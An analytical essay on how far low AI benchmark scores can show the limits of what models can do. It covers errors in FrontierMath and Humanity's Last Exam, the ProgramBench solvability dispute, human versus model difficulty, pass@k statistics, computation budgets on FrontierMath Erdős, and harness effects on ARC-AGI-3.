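FrontierMath also contained faulty problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Its list of changes records 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of what must have been 350.

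Mathematicians chose FrontierMath's problems without filtering for ones that models failed, so there is no reason to expect errors to be concentrated in its hardest tier. Tier 4 had errors in 19 of 50 problems (38%), compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the other tiers. If every error had caused a correct answer to score zero, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. The real loss was probably smaller, because some errors may not have affected the answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but barely changed the ranking of models. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

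Humanity's Last Exam, unlike FrontierMath, selected questions that models had failed. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, an essay on errors in AI tests, reports that researchers at the science organisation FutureHouse found that "about 30% of chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". The figure covers only those two subjects. The screening could produce a rate that high from ordinary carelessness by the academics who wrote the questions. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts to write a question the models would fail was a separate question, and that 5% of them, or 3,500, had a wrong answer in the answer key. Nearly all of those would pass the screening, since a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They would then make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers would have had to catch most of these errors to bring the rate back down to 5%.

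### The dispute over ProgramBench

The argument over ProgramBench, a programming benchmark released in May 2026, is about whether its tasks are possible at all. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a finished program and its user documentation, and the model must write new source code that behaves the same way. The model can run the program on any input, but it can't inspect the program's machine code or use the internet. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, a large package for processing video and audio.

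An AI agent with access to the original source code wrote most of the tests, and the model being tested never sees them. There are 248,853 tests in all, with a median of 770 per program. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test for that task. None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried solved any task. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

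*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that the test writer could read the source code and the solver could not, so the tests may cover behaviour that a solver has no reason to look for. Its extreme case is a program that behaves normally until somebody types a secret string. A solver could type that string, but if it is 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. The essay also gives a real example from seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The tests cover two subcommands, including `kfreq`, that the essay says are missing from the documentation given to the model.

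*Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) criticizes the machine-written tests as weak. For cmatrix, a program that draws an animation, most of the tests check how it handles command-line options, and the few on the animation check only that something happened. The criticism is fair, but weak tests can't explain the zero scores, because they make a task easier to pass.

Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that the tasks are "solvable by construction". Every test checks something that the original program visibly and consistently does, so the solver can find the right output by running the same command. They threw out any test that the original program did not pass consistently. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. They regard a model's failure to think of an odd combination of options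 as part of the difficulty, since thorough exploration is one of the skills they want to measure.

The seqtk example contradicts their audit. If the essay is right about it, that task is unfair, though the other 199 might still be fine. The larger disagreement is over what "solvable" should mean. The original program passes all the tests, so a passing program exists, and a solver could in principle observe everything the tests check. But a good programmer might not discover all of it within six hours and 1,000 steps, the limits Yang and colleagues set for each run. They did no human study and guess that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. A reader who commented on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* pointed out that if people would also score zero, a zero for the models is not much of a signal.

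All-or-nothing scoring makes the result look even starker, because a score of 0% is possible even when the programs get nearly everything right. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the rest. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about 0.04%. The true chance would be higher, because one missing feature can fail many tests at once, so real failures tend to cluster.

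This rule also increases the effect of unfair tests. If one test in 1,000 were unfair, and the unfair ones were scattered at random, a task with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. About 250 unfair tests among almost 250,000 would then make over half of such tasks unsolvable, and an audit could easily miss that many. If the unfair tests were concentrated in a few programs, as those for the two seqtk subcommands would be, they would affect far fewer tasks.

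Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a single failed test can be a sign of a fundamental flaw in the program. The rule also does not fully explain the low scores. Even when passing 95% of the tests was enough, the best model succeeded on only 6 of the 200 tasks, and six of the nine models succeeded on none.

GPT-5.5 solved one task a week after the launch, according to Snorkel AI (2026), so at least one task is possible under the benchmark's own rules. In an interview published by Snorkel AI, Yang recalls people telling him that SWE-bench looked impossible when it came out. That history also supports his critics, because although models went on to solve about four fifths of SWE-bench Verified, around 82 of its 500 problems were close to impossible.

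### What repairs the inference, and what it costs

An item can have a reference solution and still be unfair. Every SWE-bench problem came with a human repair that passed the tests, but a different correct repair could still fail them. A person passing the item under the same rules, starting with only what the model gets, is much better proof that it is fair, but getting that proof takes a lot of time. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. At one week per task, which may be optimistic, one engineer would need about four years to finish ProgramBench.

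Benchmark builders can save money by having people attempt a random sample of the items, which also provides a human baseline for the models' scores. If qualified people solve 18 of 20 sampled tasks, most of the benchmark must be solvable, and a model that scores zero has really failed under those conditions. If they solve none, the tasks might be broken or just very hard. Builders can also save money by choosing only tasks that look manageable. Yang and colleagues mention a similar benchmark, MirrorCode, whose developers picked four programs by hand because a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but four programs are a narrow basis for any general claim.

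For questions with short answers, a second expert can work out the answer without seeing the first one's, and the builder can keep only the questions on which they agree. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each expert is independently wrong on 10% of them, and two wrong answers rarely match. The builder keeps about 810 questions, nearly all with correct keys. The other 190 include the 100 whose original key was wrong and 90 whose key was right but whose second expert made a mistake. Those 90 are probably among the hardest questions in the set, so the check removes some of the items that the builder most wanted. It also takes twice the expert time and doesn't catch mistakes that both experts learned from the same textbook. For programming tasks, another engineer can write a fix from the description alone and see whether it passes the tests. Any fix without a function called `get_annotation`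 would have exposed the diagram-tool problem.

Partial credit limits the damage that one bad test can do, and it separates a program that nearly works from one that does nothing. But the share of tests passed can differ from the share of the program that works. If nine tenths of the tests for an animation program were about its command-line options, a version that never drew anything could score 90%. Yang and colleagues therefore treat this measure as useful only for comparing models. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests up to 100 times the weight of obscure ones, which would help, but someone would have to decide which tests are important for each of 200 programs.

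AI models have greatly reduced the work of checking benchmark items. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to review the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose builders had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each. Claude rated the test coverage of 15 tasks as poor. The author dismissed two of these as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three more, so people still have to check what the model flags. Interpreting one model's score takes even less checking, because a random sample of its failures is enough. If 30 of 50 sampled failures are on broken items, the share among all its failures is probably between 46% and 74%, and most of its failures on that set are probably not evidence of a limit.

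Once the items are corrected, scores on the old and new versions are no longer comparable. A benchmark maintainer who replied to *Every Benchmark is Broken* pointed out that rerunning older models is slow and difficult, and that developers often withdraw them. A withdrawn model can't be rerun, so its score still includes the broken items.

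## Is an item that is hard for people, or for one model, hard for every model?

A sound item enters a hard set because particular people or models found it hard. We can conclude that other models would fail it too only if we assume that difficulty carries over from one test-taker to another. That assumption is safer for some meanings of "hard" than for others.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by the school method takes 144 small multiplications and a long addition. Almost nobody can do it in their head, while a few lines of computer code get it right every time. These are three different kinds of fact about difficulty. The number of steps depends only on the item and the method for solving it, so anyone can count the steps without testing anybody. The failure rate among people depends on the item and the population, and would be lower among champion mental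 calculators. The code's failure rate of zero depends on the item and that one system.

Model *M* solves item *i* with probability *p*(*i*, *M*). The item's difficulty for that model is 1 − *p*(*i*, *M*), and its difficulty for a population is the average of this value over the members. Difficulty as a property of the item is a number *d*(*i*) that doesn't depend on who takes the test.

A tester can bound one model's success on one pool of items, under the conditions tested, using only that model's failure rate. Most claims based on hard sets extend to items that nobody has tried, on the reasoning that a model that fails problems at one level would fail anything harder. This requires a difficulty scale on which the model never does better on a harder item than on an easier one, so that *p*(*i*, *M*) ≤ *p*(*j*, *M*) whenever *d*(*i*) > *d*(*j*). A ceiling for language models in general requires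 the same scale to work for all of them.

Two models are enough to rule out a perfect scale of this kind. If one usually solves item A and fails item B, while the other does the reverse, any ordering of the two items is wrong for one of the models. Bova and his co-authors avoid the problem by assuming that a system always fails tests above its true level. A scale with a few exceptions would still be useful, provided the exceptions weren't concentrated among the hardest items, where a ceiling would be.

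### Does human difficulty predict model failure?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models up to the GPT-4 generation in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). Items that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Those models are now outdated, and more recent work has found large exceptions among items that people find hard.

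*The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, solved 47% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and 18% of those they missed all three times, so human difficulty was a reasonable guide for that model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "max" setting solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people missed every time. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason why the model did better than people, though it seemed better at generating possible answers and choosing between them.

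Three judgements per puzzle are a coarse measure of how hard it is for people. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle, there is still a 34% chance that three people in a row will fail it, so many of the 43 were probably not beyond people in general. Still, anyone who had picked these puzzles as a hard set, expecting models to fail them too, would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tests whether a simple linear formula can predict a problem's difficulty from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the problem. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for American mathematics contests and 0.81 for programming contests. The correlation was only 0.58 when the ratings came from how other language models had done on school arithmetic problems. The comparison isn't clean, because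 the problems differed as well as the ratings, and ratings based on models' attempts are noisy. But the results fit the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are different quantities, and that models represent the human one better.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) takes this further with the same kind of contest problems. Human difficulty could still be read from the activations even when it no longer predicted which problems the model would fail. When models reasoned for longer, the length of their reasoning followed human difficulty more closely, but was less related to their own chance of failure. A model may therefore write at length about a problem that people find hard and then solve it. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of difficulty diverge as models become more capable. Ceilings based on human difficulty would then be less reliable for the most capable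 models, which are the ones people mostly want ceilings for.

The best human data come from the Korean university entrance exam. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) pairs ten years of its mathematics questions with error rates for the whole national cohort of candidates. Giving models more computation changed which questions they solved as well as how many. They recovered some of the questions that people found hardest, but extra reasoning could also make them do worse. So even for one model, the order of difficulty depends partly on how long it may think. (The human rates are only a proxy here, because the researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones.)

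Such mismatches can arise when people and models fail for unrelated reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark short written answers, found no reliable link between how much human markers disagreed on an item and how badly models marked it. Human markers disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague. The researchers attribute the models' errors more to factors such as children's spelling and the way models split text into pieces. Disagreement between markers is different from failing a question, so this is only indirect evidence about hard benchmarks.

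Human difficulty often correlates with model failure, but a correlation is not enough to establish an upper bound. For that, the model must fail nearly all the items above some level of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve most of the Dutch puzzles that people found hardest.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, relies on the opposite mismatch. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For the second version, released in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate puzzles on members of the public. It kept a puzzle for its evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it within two attempts.

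This check answers the objection that the failed items might be impossible. It doesn't show that most people find them easy, because a puzzle would pass even if only two of the ten people who tried it solved it.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. When a machine fails a puzzle that ordinary people can solve without special training, he takes this as a sign that the machine lacks some of that efficiency. He cares about the gap between people and machines, so the puzzles don't have to be hard in any absolute sense. The argument is stronger if they aren't, because then nobody can explain the failure by saying the puzzle was too hard for anyone.

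That makes ARC-AGI better evidence of a real difference between people and the models tested than questions that most people would also fail. But the models' failure still doesn't set an upper bound on what they can do. The difference might lie in learning from a few examples, or in something more superficial, such as reading a grid as a string of text. Firestone's remedy of removing the suspected constraint and testing again applies here too.

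ARC-AGI and the Dutch puzzles are also a problem for any difficulty scale meant to cover both people and machines. If a model fails an item that most people solve, and solves one that most people fail, then the order of difficulty for the model is the reverse of the order for people. A low score on the first kind of item is no reason to expect failure on the second, even though people find the second kind harder.

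### Do models fail the same items?

If human difficulty doesn't reliably predict which items a model will fail, other models' failures might be a better predictor. Models learn from similar text with similar methods, so we might expect them to fail the same items.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models seem to share misconceptions.

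Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The remaining 1.6%, which every model failed, made up at most about a sixth of the 9.5% that the best model failed. At least one weaker model answered each of the others correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, a hard set built from the best model's failures would have consisted mostly of questions that another existing model had answered correctly.

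The 1.6% of questions that all 15 models failed, about one in 60, is also much more than chance would produce. If each model failed half the questions, independently of the others, all 15 would fail together on about one question in 33,000. So failures overlap heavily, but not enough to conclude from one model's failure that every model would fail. Screening with many different models is a better way to find questions that are hard for models in general, but it also raises the share of broken questions.

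A smaller comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar overlap. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model made the same mistake, both tended to be confident in it. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and 46 questions are too few to estimate the overlap precisely. They list flawed questions, shared training biases and shared misconceptions as possible explanations.

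It is harder to establish whether agreement is growing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions, which makes sense because Meta built one on a relative of the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Across the leaderboards, pairs of more accurate models agreed more often.

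If that pattern holds as models improve, their errors will become more alike. But the pattern comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, not from tracking models over time. Broken items could also explain part of it, since they make up more of a strong model's failures. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which counts as a shared error.

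The measure also covers only questions that both models failed. Two models could give identical wrong answers to the few questions they both fail, while each solves most of the questions the other fails. High agreement on wrong answers is a reason not to treat a second model's matching answer as confirmation, but it isn't evidence that the models have the same limits.

Models also seem to agree increasingly on how hard items look. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to judge how difficult exam questions would be for students. Larger models' judgements were closer to each other but no closer to the difficulty students actually experienced, partly because the models couldn't simulate someone who knew less than they did. Agreement about difficulty doesn't show that the models fail the same questions. It does suggest caution about using a panel of models' ratings to select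 hard items, since their agreement may reflect a shared error.

### Comparing people and models on one set of questions

Because difficulty depends so much on the test-taker, some researchers measure it for people and models side by side. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *ADVSCORE*, wanted a way to tell whether a set of questions written to fool models is harder for models than for people. One question in their own set, AdvQA, asks who is president of the country represented by the second letter in BRICS. A person answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

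They used item response theory, a family of statistical models of ability and difficulty, to estimate two things for each question: the chance that the most skilled person would answer it correctly, and the same chance for the most skilled model. The average gap between them, *μ*, is positive when people do better. The score for the whole set is

AdvScore = *μ* × (*κ* + *δ*),

where *κ* measures how well the questions separate skilled test-takers from unskilled ones, and *δ* measures how widely the questions vary in difficulty for people. AdvQA scored 0.31 when people read the questions and 0.34 when they heard them at a live competition. Three older sets scored between −0.03 and 0.03, so they were no longer much harder for models than for people.

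AdvScore rates a finished set of questions and isn't meant to forecast results on new ones, so it has no predictive accuracy to compare with that of other methods. Its weakness is that it depends on who takes part. The gap *μ* for AdvQA was 0.39 with people who read the questions and 0.28 with those who heard them. Sung and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say the older sets may well have been adversarial once. A stronger model could eliminate AdvQA's score too, even if the questions stayed the same.

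Some individual estimates also look unstable. For one true-or-false statement, the estimated difficulty for people is about 12,900. On an ordinary question, a gap of 5 between ability and difficulty would already make the outcome about 99% certain. So large a value suggests that there weren't enough informative responses to estimate the difficulty reliably.

### Estimating difficulty from contests between models

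Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, have models set each other problems, a method meant for a time when people can no longer write good questions for the best models or check whole answers. Each of eight models wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to solve it. The model that wrote the question could challenge a solver's answer by pointing to a specific error. Other models judged the dispute, and people with a master's degree or doctorate decided when those models disagreed. An answer counted as correct if no challenge to it succeeded.

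The researchers then estimated a strength *β* for each solver and a difficulty *θ* for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β* − *θ*))). A solver whose strength equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 2 units stronger succeeds 88% of the time. The results determine *θ*, so nobody has to label a question as hard in advance.

On questions left out of the fitting, the method predicted 92% of outcomes correctly, compared with 65% for a predictor that used only the overall success rate. But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so much of the method's accuracy probably comes from knowing which model is answering. Predicting which questions GPT-5.2 fails would be a tougher test.

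Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they stress that later critics may refute an answer that current ones accept. A larger problem for upper bounds is that they discard any question if the model that wrote it can't defend its own answer. This is a sensible guard against impossible questions, but it also means that every question in the set has apparently been solved by at least one of the eight models, so the set can't contain a sound problem that is beyond all of them.

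### Rating what an item demands

The most ambitious alternative is to describe the item itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for the demands an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5+. The researchers call the result ADeLe (annotated demand levels). In a check on 900 ratings, GPT-4o's agreement with a panel of five researchers from the team averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

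To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate at each level, using only the items on which no other demand is rated higher. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and an item demands 4, the researchers would predict failure and attribute it to that shortfall.

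A model's score depends on how many hard items a benchmark contains, but its ability, measured this way, does not. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science items right. If a builder repeated each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so its ability would stay at 4.3.

Difficulty ratings don't protect the ability estimate when items are chosen because the model failed them. Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 items rated at level 4, and a benchmark builder keeps only the 400 it failed. These are still rated 4, but the model's success rate at that level is now zero, so its estimated ability drops. The ratings would correct for this only if they captured everything that made those 400 items harder for the model than the other 600.

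Zhou and colleagues tested how much these ratings capture. For each of 15 models, they trained a predictor on the ratings of items the model had already attempted, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The predictor then estimated the model's probability of success on each new item. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that an item the model solved gets a higher predicted probability than an item it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

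| What the predictor used | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Three ratings: unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model on known tasks, but they held up better on new benchmarks. The last row comes from the supplement to the *Nature* version, where Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor with only three of its ratings: how unusual the item is, how long a competent person would need for it, and how hard the answer is to guess. Although none of these is a cognitive skill, the three predict a good deal of success and failure.

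Benchmark builders can make an item harder by making it longer, with many simple steps that must all be right. A low score on such items may reflect accumulated slips rather than a missing skill, as with ProgramBench's all-or-nothing scoring.

The results for the strongest model matter more for setting a ceiling than the averages in the table. Using all 19 ratings, the predictor scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 on new benchmarks. Given one item that o1 solved and one that it failed, the predictor would rate the failed item as more likely to be solved 29% of the time. It is useful for deciding where to rely on o1, but far too inaccurate to support a claim that o1 can't do items above some level.

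Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of very hard items. Even at level 5, the best models' success rates were well above zero, so the data included no level at which these models reliably failed. To fit a curve anyway, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, assumed every model would fail there, and gave that point half the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

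The scales also refer to people, because Zhou and colleagues spaced the levels so that roughly one person in 10 would solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A model's ability on these scales doesn't change when someone releases a new model, which is an advantage over AdvScore and the contests. But the order of the items still follows human difficulty, and that order seems to be least reliable for the strongest models.

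## How much of a failure is due to the test conditions?

Whether a model solves an item also depends on how the test is run. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the third version of ARC-AGI with two different harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Both harnesses used the same games and the same model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to its input. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model couldn't score higher.

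More attempts, more computation per attempt, different tools, a different prompt or further training can also turn a failure into a success.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving an item on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is

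pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, while 100 attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. A tester who stopped at ten would usually see the same result as with a model that could never solve it.

After *n* failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), by the same reasoning as for the 50 contest problems. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

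| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that Epoch gives to each model four times. A model that fails a problem all four times could still have a success rate as high as 53% per attempt on that problem.

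This limit applies to only one item under one set of conditions, and it holds only if the attempts are independent. If testers always take the model's most probable output, the model will give the same answer every time, so a thousand failures provide no more evidence than one.

The score at one attempt does not determine a benchmark's pass@k, which is an average over its items. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models that both score 50% at the first attempt. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, the first model would score 99.9% and the second would still score 50%.

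To estimate pass@*k*, researchers collect a fixed number of outputs for each problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* outputs would include at least one of those. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 outputs per problem, so a single correct output gives a pass@128 of 50%.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on programming contest problems and rated them on the scale used for human contestants, where someone has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from one to ten raised the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, from 1793 to 2334. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it could make several attempts and run code in a terminal. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for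 most of the remaining gap of about 400 points.

The model still solved none of the problems rated above 3000, the hardest tier, in ten attempts. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant rated 2334 would solve a problem rated 3000 only about 2% of the time, so a score near zero on that tier is about what we would expect from the model's results on easier problems.

### What a budget buys in research mathematics

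Running longer or more attempts costs more money, so most tests set a budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

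GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
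| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The number of conjectures that Astra can solve depends on the budget. With a limit of $150, it would not have completed any of its four proofs of No. 126, unless telling it about the limit had made it work more cheaply. But getting the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the official run, because most of the extra attempts failed.

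Even the official score of 2 depends on the prices used to enforce the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, explains that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved No. 1 during this run, but Epoch excluded that success because its true cost, $405, was over budget. The error also affected the balance Astra saw. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left, and it might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

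Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 45% for a conjecture with five failures and 78% for one with two. Pooling the attempts wouldn't give a fair limit on Astra's average success rate for conjectures like these, because the 56 are what remained after removing the ones Astra solved. The pooled limit would be 3 divided by 172, or 1.7%. If Astra's true chance of solving No. 548 is one in three per attempt, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time, and No. 548 would then have been counted among the failures. A few of the 56 may well be conjectures of that sort.

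The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So at least 12 of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve were solvable, though that doesn't show that Astra could have solved them with a larger budget.

Requiring models to write proofs in Lean can also cause failures. An OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version of its argument ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the argument needed. A model might therefore find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

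More help doesn't always raise the score. Epoch's harness lets the model delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. On another set of open conjectures, neither feature improved on a basic setup with minimal tools.

### What the harness changed on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of the earlier versions with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how few actions the player uses compared with people. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

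ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it preserves a model's earlier thinking only through the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

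| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and at high effort it is 45. More reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but generally helped with the standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so too small a budget doesn't explain the standard runs' lower scores, though a tester with only the standard harness might have concluded that Astra needed more computation.

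OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation after the model scored only 7.8%. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

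OpenAI benefits when its models score higher, so its account needed checking. ARC Prize found a large effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra, which provides much of that check.

The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. According to OpenAI, the models aren't told how the benchmark scores them. A model that isn't told that its score depends on how many actions it takes has no particular reason to take fewer, though Astra with the adapter used fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels.

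ARC Prize is keeping the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because the organisation believes that a future system with general human-level intelligence should be able to work within it. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings that its customers use. Both are reasonable ways to compare models, but an upper bound on what a model can do must be at least as high as the better of the two results.

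Mixing the two harnesses also distorts the measured progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but part of the apparent gain came from giving only the newer model a better memory.

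### Does pass@k mark the edge of a model's ability?

A single attempt can fail through bad luck, so one remedy is to make hundreds of attempts and see whether any of them succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k in this way to compare models trained to reason with the base models they started from. The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method in which a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful solutions more likely.

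The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% at one attempt but fell at 256 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics contest, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

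Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones, and they treat the base model as an upper bound on the trained model. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, does expand what it can solve. If they are right, a model that fails a problem hundreds of times before this kind of training would still be unable to solve it afterward, however well the training worked on other problems. That would be a substantial limit, but this conclusion depends on pass@k being a good measure of what a model can do.

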